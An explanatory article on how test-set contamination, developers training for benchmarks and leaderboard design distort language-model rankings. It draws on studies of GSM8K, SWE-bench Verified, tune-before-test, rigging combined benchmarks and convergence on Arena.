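The leading models may have seen GSM8K even though their scores didn't drop on new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data for that model alone. Zhang, Da and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

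Contamination also matters more on some tests than on others. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* found that long solutions are exponentially harder to memorise than short ones, and that further training on fresh data weakens the effect of contamination. A multiple-choice test, with answers only a few tokens long, should therefore be more vulnerable to contamination than a test that asks for a long proof or program.

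### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

Programming tests can have this problem too. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI had examined the remaining unsolved problems.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. In most of the faulty tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned. In others, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model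 could score at most 83.6%, not far above the record.

Inside knowledge becomes valuable when developers can train for a benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

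OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over up to 15 turns each, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the human solution or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

This shows that models from three companies were contaminated, but not how much the contamination raised their scores. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered. Its conclusion that further gains no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work is therefore stronger than its evidence. OpenAI switched to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete solution.

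### Older and newer models after equal preparation

Fresh questions can expose contamination but not training on the test task. A model trained on thousands of school mathematics problems will also do well on GSM1k, because the new problems are of the same kind. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore trained every model on the same task data and tested them all again.

They studied 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no separate training to follow instructions. They divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe practices such as adding question-and-answer data to the training text. Larger training runs give better models, so they allowed for computing power with the formula

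accuracy = r + a·max(0, log C − c) + d·N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so d is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computing power.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data and tested them again. They used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. ARC is a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

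| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the gaps in the last column was statistically significant. The researchers also created a gap on purpose by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the rest, and the advantage disappeared once all the copies got the same training.

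For ARC and HellaSwag, the scoring program normally checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of answers. In that format, newer models had no significant advantage on ARC, HellaSwag or even MMLU. Memorising the questions should have helped in either format, so the newer models had probably become better at answering multiple-choice questions without learning more about the subjects.

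The result for mathematics is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 problems may teach a model mathematics as well as familiarize it with the test, and a developer who included such problems in the original training data has improved the model for anyone who needs arithmetic. Users can also benefit from newer models in ways that the formula leaves out. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, with a similar amount of training compute, and a smaller model takes much less compute to run.

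### Competing with the model one place above

If preparation raises scores, developers have a reason to do more of it than their rivals. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) analyse this competition as a game in *Leaderboard Incentives*. Each developer's model has a latent quality θ, which the other developers know but the leaderboard's organiser doesn't. A developer can put effort e into training for the benchmark, at a cost c(e), and the model then scores v(θ, e). The developer in place j receives a reward Rⱼ, such as publicity or customers, and its payoff is that reward minus the cost of its effort.

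Suppose A's model would score 80% without preparation and B's would score 79%. First place is worth 10 units and second place 4, and each extra point requires either developer to spend one unit. B can overtake A by spending slightly more than one unit, and gains six by taking first place. A can then retake the lead for a similarly small amount, and so on. Once A reaches 85%, B would have to spend more than the six units it would gain, so B gives up and spends nothing. Then A is wasting five units, since it would lead anyway. If A stops spending, B can overtake it again.

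The example therefore has no equilibrium, or stable outcome, because one of the two can always do better by changing its effort. Chen and colleagues proved a more general result. They assumed that better models score higher at any level of effort, that extra effort brings smaller and smaller gains, and that the extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises. Under these assumptions, any stable outcome ranks the models by quality. The developer with the weakest model would be last however much effort it made, so it makes none. The next one up then has no need to defend its place, so it also makes no effort, and the same argument applies all the way to the top.

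The only possible stable outcome is therefore one in which nobody trains for the benchmark. It breaks down if even one developer can profitably overtake the model directly above it. If E is the effort that the model in place r needs for this, stability requires

c(E) ≥ Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ

for every place from second to last. The condition is most likely to fail when models are close together, as they are on very easy benchmarks and on very hard ones.

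According to the paper's abstract, current benchmarks have no stable outcome. But the theorem applies only where this condition fails, and nobody has measured the rewards on a real leaderboard. The theorem also assumes that each developer chooses a single level of effort. If developers could choose at random between several levels, a stable outcome might exist, but the weaker model would sometimes win.

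### Tune-before-test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes everywhere took it up. For language models, the equivalent is tune-before-test, also called train-before-test, in which the organiser gives every model the same task-specific training before scoring it.

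Training for the benchmark can remove a stronger model's advantage and discourage developers from seeking a new one. Suppose a weaker model always needs twice as much training as a stronger one to reach the same score. The weaker model's developer needs only 10 more steps to catch up if the organiser gives both models 10 steps of training, but another 1,000 if the organiser gives both 1,000.

Under the assumptions of Chen and colleagues, more tuning never makes overtaking easier. Once overtaking takes at least as much effort as the reward is worth at every place in the ranking, the outcome in which nobody adds effort is stable, and it ranks the models by quality. But the assumptions don't guarantee that tuning will ever reach this point, which requires overtaking to keep getting harder. In the example of A and B, each point takes one unit of effort however much the models have already trained,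 so tuning both would change nothing.

Researchers trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on Winogrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. They treated size as a measure of quality, trained each model for up to 3,000 steps with eight examples per step, and fitted a curve to its scores. Without initial tuning, 18 extra steps were enough for one model to overtake another. If every model had first been tuned for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 extra steps to do the same.

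The second number comes from extending the curves to more than 100 times the range of the experiment, and it would mean training on about 3 million examples. It is good evidence that overtaking becomes much harder, but it doesn't establish exactly how much harder. The models also differed greatly in size, while leading models from rival companies may be almost equal in quality. On HellaSwag, further training could not let a smaller model catch up with a larger one. The assumptions held on most of the nine benchmarks tested.

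### Known rivals and a single scale of quality

In the game, developers know exactly how good their rivals' models are, but real companies often learn this only when a model comes out. A company that wrongly believes a rival is slightly ahead may train for the benchmark even if tuning has made overtaking unprofitable. Scores are also noisy, so a slightly weaker model can come first by luck, and a little extra effort can improve its chances of coming first without guaranteeing it.

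The game also puts every model on one scale of quality. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but trailed in software engineering, so there may be no single correct ranking. Chen and colleagues can allow for several abilities by weighting each one for a particular benchmark. Tune-before-test could then rank models correctly for that benchmark, but the correct ranking could change if the weights were different.

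There is some evidence that models fall on a single scale when they have had equal preparation. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement between two benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after tuning, which means the share of pairs in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%. One number per model also accounted for nearly all the variation in scores after tuning. However, about one pair in eight still changed order between two benchmarks, and those pairs may include the closest competitors.

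A ranking after tuning also measures how good a model can become with some adaptation, which is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune it. Someone who will use the model as it is needs the ordinary score, and a developer whose model handles unfamiliar tasks well without tuning deserves credit for that. The organiser must also be able to train every model, which for closed models requires the companies' cooperation.

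### Choosing the tuning data

The organiser's choice of training data can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Many benchmarks also have no suitable training data. MMLU, for example, tests general knowledge, but the training questions that come with it mostly test reading comprehension.

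Wang and Heckel propose a training method that needs only one example with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on that example first teaches the model the format. The model then answers each benchmark question several times and is rewarded for matching its own most common answer, so this stage doesn't use the correct answers. To check whether the method overfits the benchmark, they trained models on half of the MATH500 questions and found that accuracy was nearly the same on both halves.

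They used the method to re-test models that other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-Math further on mathematical reasoning. In the published results, the versions with 7 billion parameters beat the original by an average of 27 points. When every model had the same preparation, the gap almost vanished, and the original did better than several of the further-trained versions. Even then, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the answers of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel saw a similar pattern in some Llama models, but their tests don't cover the largest models.

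### Training for part of a combined benchmark

A developer may be able to lead a benchmark with many tasks without preparing for all of them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Training a model on one task's test data is like bribing a voter to move a candidate up the ballot. They calculate the smallest number of tasks each model would need to train on to come first.

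When a leaderboard ranks models by average score, a developer can take the lead by training for a single task. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 5 points over ten tasks, or 50 points in total. If it scores 40% on one task, a perfect score there would add 60 points and put it in front. A leaderboard can instead use the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. A perfect score on a task then counts no more than narrowly beating every other model.

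The table gives the number of tasks that the median model would need to train on. The data cover 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks won against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

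These figures include weak models that nobody would expect to win. Strong contenders need to train on fewer tasks to come first. When MMLU models are ranked by average score, three of them (14%), including the existing leader, could come first by training on five subjects or fewer, but only the existing leader could when they are ranked by mean win rate.

The calculation favours the developer because it assumes that training on a task gives a perfect score and never harms performance elsewhere. That is plausible if the model has memorised the test questions, but not if it has only been trained on similar ones. Gordienko and colleagues also proved that, under the mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, since they found exact answers for both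 benchmarks with standard software.

Like average ranks, mean win rates can reverse the order of two models when other models join or leave the leaderboard. HELM, a collection of language model tests, first used the mean win rate. Its organisers switched to average scores for HELM Capabilities in 2025, partly because of this drawback.

### Does competition make models more alike?

Developers who prepare for the same tests could end up with interchangeable models. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, distinguish between models reaching similar overall levels and models developing the same strengths and weaknesses. In their theoretical model, developers divide their investment among several abilities to win as many comparisons as possible. Developers who are equally good at improving each ability can end up with identical models, while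 those with different advantages may specialise. But in one example, two developers with very different advantages arrived at almost the same balance of abilities.

They then examined records from March 2024 to September 2026 from Arena, the site where visitors vote between two models' answers. The models' overall levels had clearly become more similar. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth shrank by 66%. More developers also came close to the top, so a few companies releasing more models does not fully explain the narrowing.

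To compare developers' strengths, Raman and colleagues took the ratings of each developer's best model in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, and subtracted the model's overall level and each category's average. The resulting profiles were about as similar between developers as random reshuffling would produce, although some groups stood out. Google's and Meta's models, for example, were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was above its expected level in every quarter or below it in every quarter.

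Developers also tended to catch up where they were behind. For every 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next model gained about 4.8 extra points there. Measurement error can produce this pattern, since an unluckily low rating tends to rise next time, but a separate check suggested it wasn't the whole explanation. Differences between developers' strengths grew at first and have since shrunk.

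In the game that Chen and colleagues describe, a more crowded leaderboard gives developers more reason to train for it, because overtaking the next model is easier. The Arena records can't show whether this is happening, or whether leaderboards caused the crowding. Rivals' scores may also have converged because the developers read the same research and use similar chips.
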